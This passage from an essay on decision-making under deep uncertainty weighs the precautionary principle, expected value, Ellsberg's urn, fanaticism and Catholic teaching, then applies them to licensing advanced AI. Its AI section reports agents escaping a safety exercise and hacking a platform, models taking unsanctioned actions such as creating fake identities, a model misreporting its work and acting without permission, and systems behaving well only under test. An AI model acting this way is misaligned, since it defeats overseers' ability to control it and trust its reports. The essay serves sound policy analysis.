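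- *Archimedes*: if a non-fatal outcome becomes likelier at the expense of a better one, some noticeable fall in the chance of a fatal outcome would exactly make up for it.
- *Total order*: people can rank all their options, and if they prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C.
- *Dominance*: if one option turns out at least as well as another in every scenario, people don't prefer the other.

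None of these requires numerical probabilities, only rough comparisons, so the proof is a problem for the kind of procedure people need under deep uncertainty. The conflict is mainly between precaution and the Archimedes condition. Suppose an engineer changes the design of a dam so that it is less likely to burst but will probably supply less water. The Archimedes condition implies that the two changes could balance exactly, so that the town is indifferent between the designs. But the precaution condition implies that if the chance of bursting falls far enough, the town must prefer the new design, however little water it supplies.

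One of Boyer-Kassem's three replies is that the proof works only if people can list the possible outcomes. Many defenders of precaution most want to apply it when people can't, as when industrial chemicals did damage to the ozone layer that nobody had foreseen.

He also argues that the Archimedes condition denies what defenders of precaution believe, which is that ordinary benefits can't make up for a greater chance of catastrophe. It is therefore no surprise that combining the condition with this belief produces a contradiction. Peterson introduced the condition for this proof, and it isn't part of standard decision theory.

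Finally, Peterson's precaution condition looks only at the most likely fatal outcome of each option. Boyer-Kassem imagines a repair team at a leaking nuclear plant. To put numbers on his example, suppose one repair method could kill the team in only one way, with a 10% chance, and another could kill them in four ways, each with a 4% chance. By Peterson's condition, the team should use the second method, because its most likely fatal outcome has a 4% chance rather than 10%. But the second method's total chance of death is 16%, and no cautious person would choose it over the first.

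This last reply shows that Peterson stated precaution badly, but a better statement may not remove the conflict. Stewart proves a more general result without the total order and dominance conditions, so it holds even for people who can't compare every pair of options. He limits the precaution condition to options with a single catastrophic outcome each, which avoids the repair-team problem. He also weakens the Archimedes condition so that it requires only one pair of options where the one notably more likely to end in catastrophe is still acceptable. Anyone who wants to keep the precaution condition has to deny that such a pair exists.

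When the catastrophe is a death, Catholic moralists can't say that. They allow surgery for serious reasons, so they could hardly forbid a patient to choose an operation with a 2% risk of death over one with a 1% risk if only the riskier one was likely to restore her sight. They therefore have to reject Peterson's precaution condition as a general rule, and the Compendium gives them no reason to accept it, since it lets benefits count. A Catholic could consistently apply the condition to human extinction alone, but would then have to refuse any noticeable increase in the chance of extinction, whatever the benefit.

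Peterson's proof doesn't refute Francis's reversed burden of proof, because that rule isn't Peterson's condition either. If the supporters of two dangerous projects both fail to show that their projects are safe, neither project goes ahead as planned, and the rule doesn't tell anyone to prefer the less dangerous one.

Stewart suggests using the two kinds of reasoning one after the other. People first list every probability they can't reasonably exclude, and keep only the options that have the highest expected value under at least one of them. From these, they choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest. Paul Bartha and his colleagues reverse the order. They avoid catastrophe first and then maximise expected value among the remaining options, which is closer to how Aquinas excludes bad means before he looks for a fitting one.

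Suppose the government agrees that the chance of danger is between 1% and 20%, and considers only the first two columns of the table. Continuing is best near the bottom of that range and slowing is best in the rest of it, so Stewart's method rules out halting. At 20%, the expected value of continuing is 100 − 220 = −120, and that of slowing is 70 − 24 = 46, so the government slows. If the highest reasonable estimate were 60%, halting would remain an option. Slowing would then have an expected value of 70 − 72 = −2, and halting 0, so the government would halt. The government would not need to know the probability of danger, but it would have to defend its upper limit.

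## Whether probabilities and very large numbers can be left out

Stewart's method still relies on a range of probabilities, and defenders of expected value would say that no government can avoid using probabilities altogether. In their view, people who choose consistently under uncertainty act as if they had assigned probabilities to the outcomes, even if they never state them.

### The case for expected value

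The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave this argument its best-known form in 1944, starting from preferences instead of numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the idea with holidays. Suppose you prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. To measure how strong these preferences are, someone offers to swap your trip to Bangkok for a lottery ticket that will send you to either Cardiff or Amsterdam. If Amsterdam scores 0 and Cardiff scores 1, and you think the swap is exactly fair when the chance of Cardiff is three in four, Bangkok must score 0.75, which is the expected value of the ticket.

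Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences meet four conditions, or axioms, has a scale like this and chooses as if maximising expected value on it. In plain words, the axioms are:

- *Completeness* and *transitivity*, which Peterson combined as total order: you can rank any two options, even if only as equals, and your ranking never goes round in a circle.
- *Continuity*: if B comes between A and C in your ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. So no outcome is so terrible that you would refuse even the smallest chance of it for the sake of a modest gain.
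- *Independence*: if two lotteries offer the same chance of the same prize, you ignore that prize and choose by what differs.

These lotteries have known odds, which a minister facing a new technology lacks. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended the result to choices without known odds. If you would rather bet on rain tomorrow than on a coin landing heads, for the same prize, you are treating rain as more likely than heads. Savage proved that if enough of your preferences are consistent in certain ways, exactly one set of probabilities matches them. His version of independence is the *sure-thing principle*, under which a situation where two options give the same result should not affect your choice between them.

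*Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* calls such theorems the most compelling arguments for maximising expected value, and some of their axioms are hard to give up. Suppose a council plans to build a dam. It would swap the dam for water tanks and the tanks for new pipes, and then pay €1,000 to return to the dam. Its preferences violate the transitivity axiom, and after these trades it has its original plan and €1,000 less.

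The theorems are a serious challenge to anyone who hopes to leave probabilities out. With the scores invented earlier for AI policy, slowing development was best only if the chance of danger was between about 3% and 58%. A government that accepted those scores and slowed development would be acting as if the chance lay in that range, even if it said it had no idea what the chance was.

But the theorems cover only acting "as if." Another encyclopedia's *Decision Theory* explains that the theory offers expected value as a way to assess the results of decision procedures, not as a procedure itself. Two ministers could both satisfy every axiom while one acts as if the chance of an AI catastrophe were 0.001% and the other as if it were 60%. Neither von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem nor Savage's can settle which of them is right. A minister who doesn't yet know what to prefer learns only that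 his preferences, once he has them, should be consistent.

### Which axioms people reject

Completeness is the easiest axiom to doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives the example of someone who has no preference between a career in the army and one as a priest. If he rated them equally, a slightly higher army salary would make him prefer the army, but it usually doesn't. Economists sometimes reply that he will have to choose eventually and that his choice will reveal his preference, but it may show only that he was forced to choose. Aquinas's prudence doesn't require completeness, since a council can judge two plans fitting without ranking them.

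Continuity implies that some chance of death is small enough to accept for $10. This seems wrong at first, and many people say they would accept no such chance. Yet the same people would cross a road to pick up a $10 note they had dropped, although a car might kill them. The example is a good argument that, for ordinary dangers, people do trade small risks of death for small benefits, at least when the life is their own. Arnauld and Nicole would still have to reject continuity for infinite goods, because they held that the smallest chance of salvation outweighs everything in this world.

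The economist Maurice Allais found a problem for the independence axiom. Many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. But the second choice is the first with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from both options, so under independence anyone who prefers the sure $2,400 should also prefer the 34% chance of $2,400. Defenders of the axiom call this pattern a mistake, but it could be reasonable to accept a lower average payoff in exchange for certainty, which only the first choice offers.

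### Ellsberg's urn

Daniel Ellsberg published the most important example of deep uncertainty in 1961. An urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in a proportion you don't know. Someone will draw one ball, and you choose between bets 1 and 2, then between bets 3 and 4.

| | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
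| Bet 2 | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Bet 3 | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Bet 4 | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Most people seem to prefer bet 1 to bet 2 and bet 4 to bet 3. Someone who maximises expected value and prefers bet 1 must think red is likelier than black. But if she also prefers bet 4, she must think "black or yellow" is likelier than "red or yellow", and therefore that black is likelier than red. No probabilities fit both choices. The choices also violate the sure-thing principle, which implies that yellow should make no difference because it pays the same on both bets in each pair.

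People who choose this way prefer to know the odds. The chance of winning is exactly one in three with bet 1 and two in three with bet 4, while with bet 2 it could be anything from zero to two in three. This preference is hard to call irrational, and it costs them no money here. If one draw settles both bets, holding bets 1 and 4 pays exactly $100 whatever the colour, and so does holding bets 2 and 3.

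Some experiments have found the pattern less common than most writers assume. Two economists, Al-Najjar and Weinstein, suggest another explanation for it, which is that people suspect a trick, because in real life anyone who offers you a bet may know more about it than you do. That suspicion may be mistaken in a laboratory, but it is sensible in public life, where the firm selling a new kind of dam does know more about it than the town.

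The amount of evidence matters in other cases too. Suppose you could bet on three tennis matches. In the first, you know the players are evenly matched. In the second, you know nothing about either player. In the third, you know one is far better, but not which one. If you had to give a probability, you would say 50% each time, but it seems reasonable to bet only on the first match, because the matches differ in how much you know about them, and a single probability can't show that.

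### Imprecise probabilities

Some philosophers and statisticians therefore use a range of probabilities instead of one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) suggests thinking of a person's beliefs as a committee in which each member holds one exact set of probabilities. For Ellsberg's urn, every member gives red a chance of one in three, but their figures for black range from zero to two in three. The person prefers an option if every member does, but may have no preference if the members disagree, so this approach gives up completeness.

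The philosopher Katie Steele (2007) argues in *Distinguishing indeterminate belief from "risk-averse" preferences* that sets of probabilities can make Ellsberg's choices rationally permissible, but don't by themselves explain why someone would definitely prefer bets 1 and 4. Explaining that preference requires a further rule, such as the last step of Stewart's method, which compares options by their lowest expected value. By that rule, the four bets score $33, $0, $33 and $67, so bet 1 beats bet 2 and bet 4 beats bet 3.

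That rule can be too gloomy, since it gives all the weight to the most pessimistic member. Ellsberg considered a weighted average of the best estimate and the most pessimistic one, with more weight on the best estimate when people are more confident in it. Suppose the town that could spend €2 million on a barrier against a €30 million flood has a best estimate of 5% for the chance of a flood, but its engineers can't rule out anything up to 20%. Without the barrier, the expected loss is €1.5 million on the best estimate and €6 million on the most pessimistic. If the town gives the best estimate a weight of 80%, it counts the loss as 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 6 = €2.4 million, and it builds. It would not build if it used the best estimate alone, or gave it a weight above about 89%.

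The town now has to put a number on its confidence, and that number may be as hard to justify as a probability. Ranges also have other difficulties. The philosopher Adam Elga imagines two bets on a coin that may be biased to any degree. The first loses €10 on heads and wins €15 on tails, and the second does the reverse. Either bet could have an expected value as low as −€10, so a cautious person might refuse each in turn. But anyone who accepted both would be certain to gain €5. Elga concludes that beliefs should be precise. Others reply that some decision rules forbid refusing both bets, or that refusing them is permissible. Whoever is right, governments should consider connected precautions together, because two measures that each look like a poor gamble may be safe together.

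People who want to learn from evidence can't begin by claiming to know nothing at all. They have to exclude some extreme views at the start, which is already a judgment about what is likely. Suppose the committee includes a member who is certain that the dam will burst, another who is certain that it will hold, and someone for every probability in between. After an ordinary test, the two who were certain remain certain and the others still fill the whole space between them, so the committee's range is still 0% to 100%.

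### Is a credible threat just a probable one?

Francis requires "objective information" before precaution applies, and Gardiner requires realistic outcomes. A critic could suspect that both requirements mean "probable enough" and so still rely on probability without naming it.

Some defenders of precaution take likelihood into account. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Alan Randall recommends stronger remedies when there is strong enough evidence of a serious enough threat, and he measures a threat by both its size and its likelihood. The philosopher Simon Caney tries to do without likelihood. He argues that if an activity could plausibly violate human rights, and people can avoid it without violating anyone's rights, they must treat the violation as if it were certain. This is too strong for a government with a limited budget, which would have to spend as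 much on a plausible but extremely unlikely danger as on a probable one.

Credibility and likelihood are different. Everyone has excellent evidence that a meteorite could kill someone in bed tonight, because meteorites do hit houses, but the chance for any one sleeper is tiny. The evidence that a new kind of dam will fail on limestone may be much weaker, yet nobody can call that danger remote. If credibility were the only test, people would have to protect themselves from meteorites every night. The hunter also had to ask whether a man in the bush was a real possibility or a one-in-a-billion chance. A workable version of the Catholic approach therefore has to judge both that a threat has good grounds and that it isn't remote. The second is a judgment of likelihood, though not a numerical one.

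The philosopher Greg Bognar still thinks precaution is redundant. He argues that wherever Gardiner's principle applies, people would make the same decisions if they gave every outcome the same probability and maximised expected value. But equal probabilities depend on how people divide up the outcomes, as when "bursts" became "bursts slowly" and "bursts suddenly". Gardiner's principle gives people a reason for caution that doesn't depend on how they describe the outcomes.

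A rough ordering of likelihoods is enough to choose between two options when the one with the worse possible disaster is also more likely to cause it, but not when the worse disaster is less likely. Suppose a conventional dam might leak and drown ten people, while a new design might burst and drown a thousand. Engineers agree that the leak is more likely. To compare expected deaths, the town has to know whether the leak is more than a hundred times as likely as the burst. If the engineers are sure that it is only a few times as likely, they can conclude that the conventional dam is safer without assigning a probability to either accident.

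This is still expected-value reasoning, with the separate probabilities replaced by a rough ratio. There is no sharp line between comparing likelihoods and assigning numerical probabilities. Someone who could say whether a danger was more or less likely than every event of known probability, such as rolling a six or getting ten heads in a row, would have given it a numerical probability. Under deep uncertainty people can make only a few of these comparisons, but sometimes those are enough.

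### What very large numbers do

Those comparisons concerned tens or thousands of deaths, and the arithmetic changes with very large numbers. In the scores for AI policy, a disaster after continuing counted as −1,000, and continuing was best if the chance of danger was below about 3%. If the disaster instead counts as −10¹⁷, one point for each future life in Riedener's example, the threshold falls to about 3 in 10¹⁶. Nobody could show that any powerful technology was that safe. A researcher who thought AI almost certainly harmless would have to reject continuing just as firmly as one who thought it would probably kill everyone, because the stakes alone would determine the answer.

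A big enough number makes probabilities unnecessary only because the disaster appears in just one row of the table. If slowing or halting could also end in extinction, for example because a careless rival got ahead, each option's score would depend almost entirely on its own chance of extinction. A difference of one in 10¹⁵ between two options would be worth 100 points, as much as the whole benefit of safe AI. Ministers would have to compare the two chances to fifteen decimal places, although experts disagree about the first.

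A Catholic can leave the large number out without denying that future people matter. Both Francis's rule and the duty of due care apply once a danger is grave and irreversible, and the death of everyone now alive is already both. Counting future people may add seven or eight zeros to the death toll, but under these rules it doesn't change what anyone has to do. However, this limits how much the size of a disaster can count, and such limits cause other problems.

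### Every way of avoiding fanaticism has a cost

Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, defines fanaticism as the view that however good an outcome is, a tiny chance of some enormous good is better, and however bad an outcome is, a tiny chance of some extreme disaster is worse. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call almost the same view *recklessness*. They use a story about a dying person to show how hard it is to avoid.

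God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years that works with probability 0.999. That seems well worth the risk, so you accept. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and you accept again. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and lowers the chance by a tenth of a percent. After 50,000 swaps, you hold a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and you die that night.

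Beckstead and Thomas prove that there are only three ways to respond:

- *Recklessness*: the last ticket really is better than the first.
- *Timidity*: at least one of the swaps is not an improvement, however much longer the new life would be.
- *Non-transitivity*: every swap is an improvement, but the last ticket is still no better than the first.

In his *Summary* of Beckstead and Thomas's paper, Tomi Francis compares timidity to letting yourself run out of toilet paper because a car might hit you on the way to the shop. His example of recklessness is borrowing £20,000 from a loan shark to pay for a party because you have a lottery ticket. A person can't avoid being either reckless or timid by saying that two neighbouring tickets are impossible to compare. That is already timid by Beckstead and Thomas's definition, because the person doesn't rate the later ticket as better.

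Recklessness leads to stranger results than accepting a bad bargain with the devil. Imagine a gamble with a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. The gamble is worth more than any prize it can give, so whatever you won, you would want to trade it for another play. Beckstead and Thomas also argue that, on very weak assumptions, a reckless person will prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite good.

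Timidity has problems too. The most natural way to be timid is to put a ceiling on value. Suppose enough good things happened long ago in remote galaxies to bring the total near the ceiling. Then lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would make almost no difference to the value of the world, which is absurd. This objection is less damaging to the Catholic approach, which puts a ceiling on what people owe one another, not on the value of the universe. A hunter's duty to the man in the bush doesn't depend on how many happy people lived in another galaxy. Beckstead and Thomas themselves don't insist that people ought always to choose the option with the best prospects, though they think people often should.

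Another way to be timid is to ignore very small probabilities, as the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in a letter of 1714. The answer then depends on how finely people divide the dangers. Suppose a government ignores any danger less likely than one in 10,000, and a technology has a one in 1,000 chance of killing everyone. The government has to take this danger seriously. But if an official divides it into 20 different ways it could happen, each with a chance of one in 20,000, they all fall below the threshold and the government ignores them. The same thing happens if the risk comes from many companies. If a thousand firms each run a one in 100,000 chance of catastrophe, each firm can ignore its own risk, although together they run a risk of about 1%.

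Beckstead and Thomas consider fixing this by ranking the outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the extremes whose combined probability is below the threshold. The 20 scenarios then count together, so the official's extra detail does no harm. But the rule still produces bad choices near the threshold. A government with a threshold of one in 10,000 would prefer a 0.99 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone to a 1.01 in 10,000 chance of killing ten people, because it would ignore the first danger except to break ties.

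Prudence has no exact threshold, so an official cannot get a risk under it by slightly lowering the estimate. Beckstead and Thomas allow that a vague threshold might reduce the problem. But a vague threshold also makes the decision harder to check, and two ministers may honestly disagree about whether a danger is remote. Aquinas's reason for not guarding against rare evils is that there are infinitely many of them. This suggests that, instead of using a numerical cut-off, people should group together all the ways in which one activity could cause the same disaster before they dismiss any of them.

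Ignoring small probabilities protects people from Pascal's mugger, a stranger who promises an astronomical reward in return for their wallet. But it may not refute the longtermist argument about the far future. Petra Kosonen argues that it doesn't, according to a *Summary* of her work on tiny probabilities. Her point matters for AI because many experts don't think the chance of catastrophe is tiny.

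### Where the approaches agree and where they part

Three invented cases show how much depends on the choice of method.

In the first case, a laboratory wants to release a microbe that eats plastic waste. Several independent biologists explain how it could spread to farmland and cause a famine that would kill ten million people. They put the chance at between 1% and 20%. Five years of tests would show who is right, but about 500 people would die in the meantime in floods caused by plastic in the drains. Even at 1%, releasing the microbe now would cause an expected 100,000 deaths, so testing is better on every estimate, and it is also better under maximin. The hunter's rule and *Laudato si'* support testing too, because the threat is grave and well grounded and the laboratory can't yet show that the microbe is safe.

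In the second case, a village wants to drill a well that will save ten lives. A man writes to warn, without evidence, that drilling will release a gas that kills everyone on Earth. Someone who counts 10¹⁷ future lives should stop the drilling if the chance that he is right is above one in 10¹⁶. Even someone who counts only the eight billion people now alive should stop it if the chance is above one in 800 million. It is hard to see how anyone could know that the chance is lower than that, though most people would say it is. Then a second letter arrives, warning that the gas will escape unless the village drills, and the calculation depends on which letter is slightly more likely to be right. On the Catholic approach, the village can ignore both letters, because neither contains any objective information.

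In the third case, a foundation can buy malaria nets that are certain to save 10,000 people, or fund research that has one chance in ten billion of making possible a space settlement with 10¹⁷ happy inhabitants. The expected value of the research is 10¹⁷ ÷ 10¹⁰, or ten million lives, which is a thousand times that of the nets.

| | The microbe | The letter about the well | The space settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
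| Expected value, counting 10¹⁷ future lives | Test first | Drill only if the chance is below 1 in 10¹⁶ | Fund the research |
| Expected value, counting only people now alive | Test first | Drill only if the chance is below 1 in 800 million | Buy the nets |
| Expected value, ignoring chances below one in a million | Test first | Drill, if the chance is that small | Buy the nets |
| Maximin | Test first | Don't drill, if the gas is on the list of outcomes | Buy the nets |
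| The hunter's rule and *Laudato si'* | Test first | Drill | No verdict |
| Prudence and the Compendium's comparison of alternatives | Test first | Drill | Buy the nets |

The hunter's rule and *Laudato si'* don't apply to the space settlement because they concern threats, and the research doesn't endanger anyone. Prudence does apply, and it counts against the research, because it involves choosing means suited to their end, and a plan with one chance in ten billion of working is hardly suited to its end. A longtermist would object that the people who might have lived in the settlement lose everything. The usual reply is that nobody exists to suffer the loss, while the people who need nets are alive now. This reply is harder to accept as the odds improve. If the research had one chance in ten of working, a prudent person would have to weigh it seriously against the nets, and prudence provides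 no formula for doing so.

The agreement about the microbe also depends on waiting causing few deaths. Suppose the microbe also removes a poison from drinking water, so that five years of tests would lead to 500,000 deaths instead of 500. Releasing it now is better if the chance of famine is below 5% and worse if the chance is higher, and some of the biologists' estimates are below 5% while others are above it. The government still waits if it follows maximin or compares the options by their lowest expected value in the range. Grisez's version of the hunter's rule no longer settles the matter, because waiting is not clearly the surer way to protect life.

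Under paragraph 469 of the Compendium, the government would look for other options, such as using the microbe only inside sealed water-treatment plants. If none worked, it would have to judge whether the chance of a famine was above or below one in twenty, just as someone calculating expected value would.

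## Applying the procedure to advanced AI

A decision about advanced AI is harder than the one about the microbe, because the experts don't even agree on a range for the danger. Suppose an AI company wants to train a system clearly more capable than any now on sale. It plans to first use the system internally to speed up its research, then release it to the public six months later. A government has to decide whether to allow this.

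The Catholic sources suggest six steps: take counsel, establish whether the threat is credible, decide who bears the burden of proof, compare the alternatives, choose a proportionate measure, and set a date for review. The first step comes from Aquinas and the others mainly from the Compendium and *Laudato si'*. No Church document puts the steps in this order or applies them to AI, so a Catholic could reject the sequence without disobeying the Church.

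### Taking counsel

The government first has to find out how fast AI is improving, and why. The best public evidence comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic, a leading AI company. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

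METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before is a judgment based on measurements that vary widely. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR calculated from Anthropic's benchmark scores that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, it got 1.4. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers at Anthropic saw "signs of life".

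Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. That is a respectable reason, since publishing a faster way to build AI might increase the danger under investigation, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's word.

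Aquinas advises listening to experienced people even when they can't prove what they say. A shrewd official would still ask what they stand to gain. METR took no payment from Anthropic, and it disclosed that one team member had received a job offer from the company and declined it. It also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. Partway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

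The remedy for a minister is to read the unredacted evidence. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz backs a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for it. A government that licensed the new system without reading it would resemble the council that never read the geologist's pages about limestone.

### Is the threat credible?

For the threat to come about, AI systems would have to act against the wishes of the people using them and be capable enough for this to end in catastrophe.

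There is good evidence for the first part. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped from a safety exercise in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests, including attempts to create fake online identities.

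In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Zeff (2026) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than the company's earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it did worse than its predecessor in tests of alignment, meaning how well a model does what people want. It wasn't always honest about what it had done, went ahead without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe.

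OpenAI had therefore made a model that was more capable and less honest, though presumably nobody there wanted the dishonesty. People worried about misalignment had predicted failures of this kind. It is hard to call the result an unlucky coincidence, like a software fault during a power cut, although one model doesn't establish a trend.

The second part is much less certain, because there is a large gap between a model lying about which files it changed and a model killing everyone. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. Several of the alarming incidents also happened in tests of hacking ability, where people had assigned the models to work on attacks.

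People worry about the models that come next. If AI helps researchers build better AI, which then helps them even more, AI could improve faster than anyone can test it. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) tried to estimate how much help researchers must already be getting. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the Anthropic investigation.

Her calculation starts with a model's capabilities, which depend on both computing power and better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If labour and experiments matter equally in finding better methods, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. She raises her guess to about ten because the easy ideas are found first. She says that every step is uncertain. She calls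 it a naive extrapolation that superintelligence could follow within a year, and it would fail if, for example, experiments became the bottleneck. But Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

The threat counts as credible because it has a specific mechanism, there is evidence for several parts of that mechanism, and knowledgeable people have examined it and found no flaw. The danger also has to be more than remote. The testimony of company chiefs is some evidence that it is, because slowing down would hurt their businesses. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI was advancing too fast for researchers to continue safely. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac 2026), in the *New York Times*, reported that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX soon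 agreed that the pace should be slower.

A sceptic could reply that rules on AI might benefit the companies already ahead. President Donald Trump said that "very negative forces" were raising exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. The concerns may well be exaggerated, but an official would have to explain which part of the mechanism fails before dismissing them at this step.

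The threat from the proposed system therefore passes the test, but the threat from models already on sale is much weaker, so the government can treat the two differently.

### Can anyone prove such a system safe?

Under the reversed burden of proof in *Laudato si'*, the company has to show that its system won't do serious harm. AI companies sometimes accept something like this already. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not "rule out" that Astra, then in development, had critical hacking abilities. It expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. OpenAI acted without waiting for proof of the danger, but it chose the test itself, judged the results and decided how to respond.

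Nobody can strictly prove that a general-purpose AI system is safe. Testers can try only a limited number of situations, and millions of users will soon find others. A system that recognised a test might behave well only during the test. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) states that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. A mathematical proof would need an exact definition of harm and a model of everything the system could affect, and nobody has either. If Francis's "conclusive demonstrations" have to be proofs of this sort, the company can never build its system, and it may have to withdraw the ones it already sells.

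A company can produce an argument, backed by evidence, that outsiders can challenge. In 2025, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by two of its models was very low but not negligible (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). When Anthropic made a similar case about automated research in its February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, and METR objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about low catastrophic risk in August, but thought the July models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

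METR rejected one of these arguments and partly accepted another, so outside review can be more than a formality. A government could read Francis's rule as requiring the company to answer every specific and well-supported account of how its system might cause a disaster, and requiring independent experts with full access to find the answers sound. Engineers do roughly this for bridges. They state what loads a bridge must carry and show that it can carry more, but they don't prove that it will never fall.

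This reading is weaker than the word "conclusive" suggests. It also brings likelihood back in, because experts who call the remaining danger "low" are judging how likely it is.

Timing is also a problem, because the company has no system to test before training begins. At that stage it can show only that its computers are secure, that it will isolate and monitor the system, and that smaller versions behaved well. It therefore has to meet the burden of proof again before it uses the system internally, and once more before release. A government that examined only the release would miss the months in which the system was already helping to design its successor. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, seems to accept the principle. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports her saying that the company wanted its models to be safe during development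 as well as after release.

### Two proposals to prohibit superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, a group of scientists and public figures issued a Statement on Superintelligence through the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would stay in place until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports it (Hardin 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

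One Catholic signatory is Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar whom the institute describes as "Papal AI Advisor". His signature does not commit the pope, just as the scientists at the Vatican's study week did not commit the Church to GM crops. Leo XIV has asked only for "a slower pace".

In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Their summary (Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*) describes a permanent ban combined with a temporary pause on all advanced AI development. Individuals who tried to get around either could face up to 20 years in prison.

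| | *Laudato si'*, paragraph 186 | Statement on Superintelligence | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Any project that may do serious and irreversible damage | AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks | AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity |
| Trigger | Objective information about the danger | Any attempt to develop such AI | Any attempt to develop or deploy such AI; the pause covers all advanced AI |
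| Way out | A conclusive demonstration of safety, or a change to the project | Scientific consensus and public support | None for the ban; the pause ends when a new agency has working rules |
| Judge | None named | None named | A new federal agency |

The Statement comes closer to Francis's rule, because both allow a safe project to go ahead. Its signatories disagree about whether it calls for a ban. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, describes it as an unequivocal call for a global ban. The text supports both readings, since development would stop now and could resume only on conditions that may take decades to meet.

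Scientific consensus isn't quite the same as a demonstration, because most scientists might remain unpersuaded by a sound safety argument for years, or accept a bad one. Governments could still apply a test of consensus more easily than a test of "conclusive" demonstration, because someone can count opinions. The demand for public support has no equivalent in paragraph 186, though it resembles Francis's wish to give local people a special place at the table. Public support would answer the objection that people who never agreed to the danger have to live with it, but it is no evidence that a system is safe.

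It is unclear whose support would count. In the institute's own poll of Americans, 64% said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, says that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He seems to infer this from the 5% who favour unregulated development, but someone can want regulation and still want their country to build it first. The poll also left out people in places like Lagos and Manila, who would share the danger.

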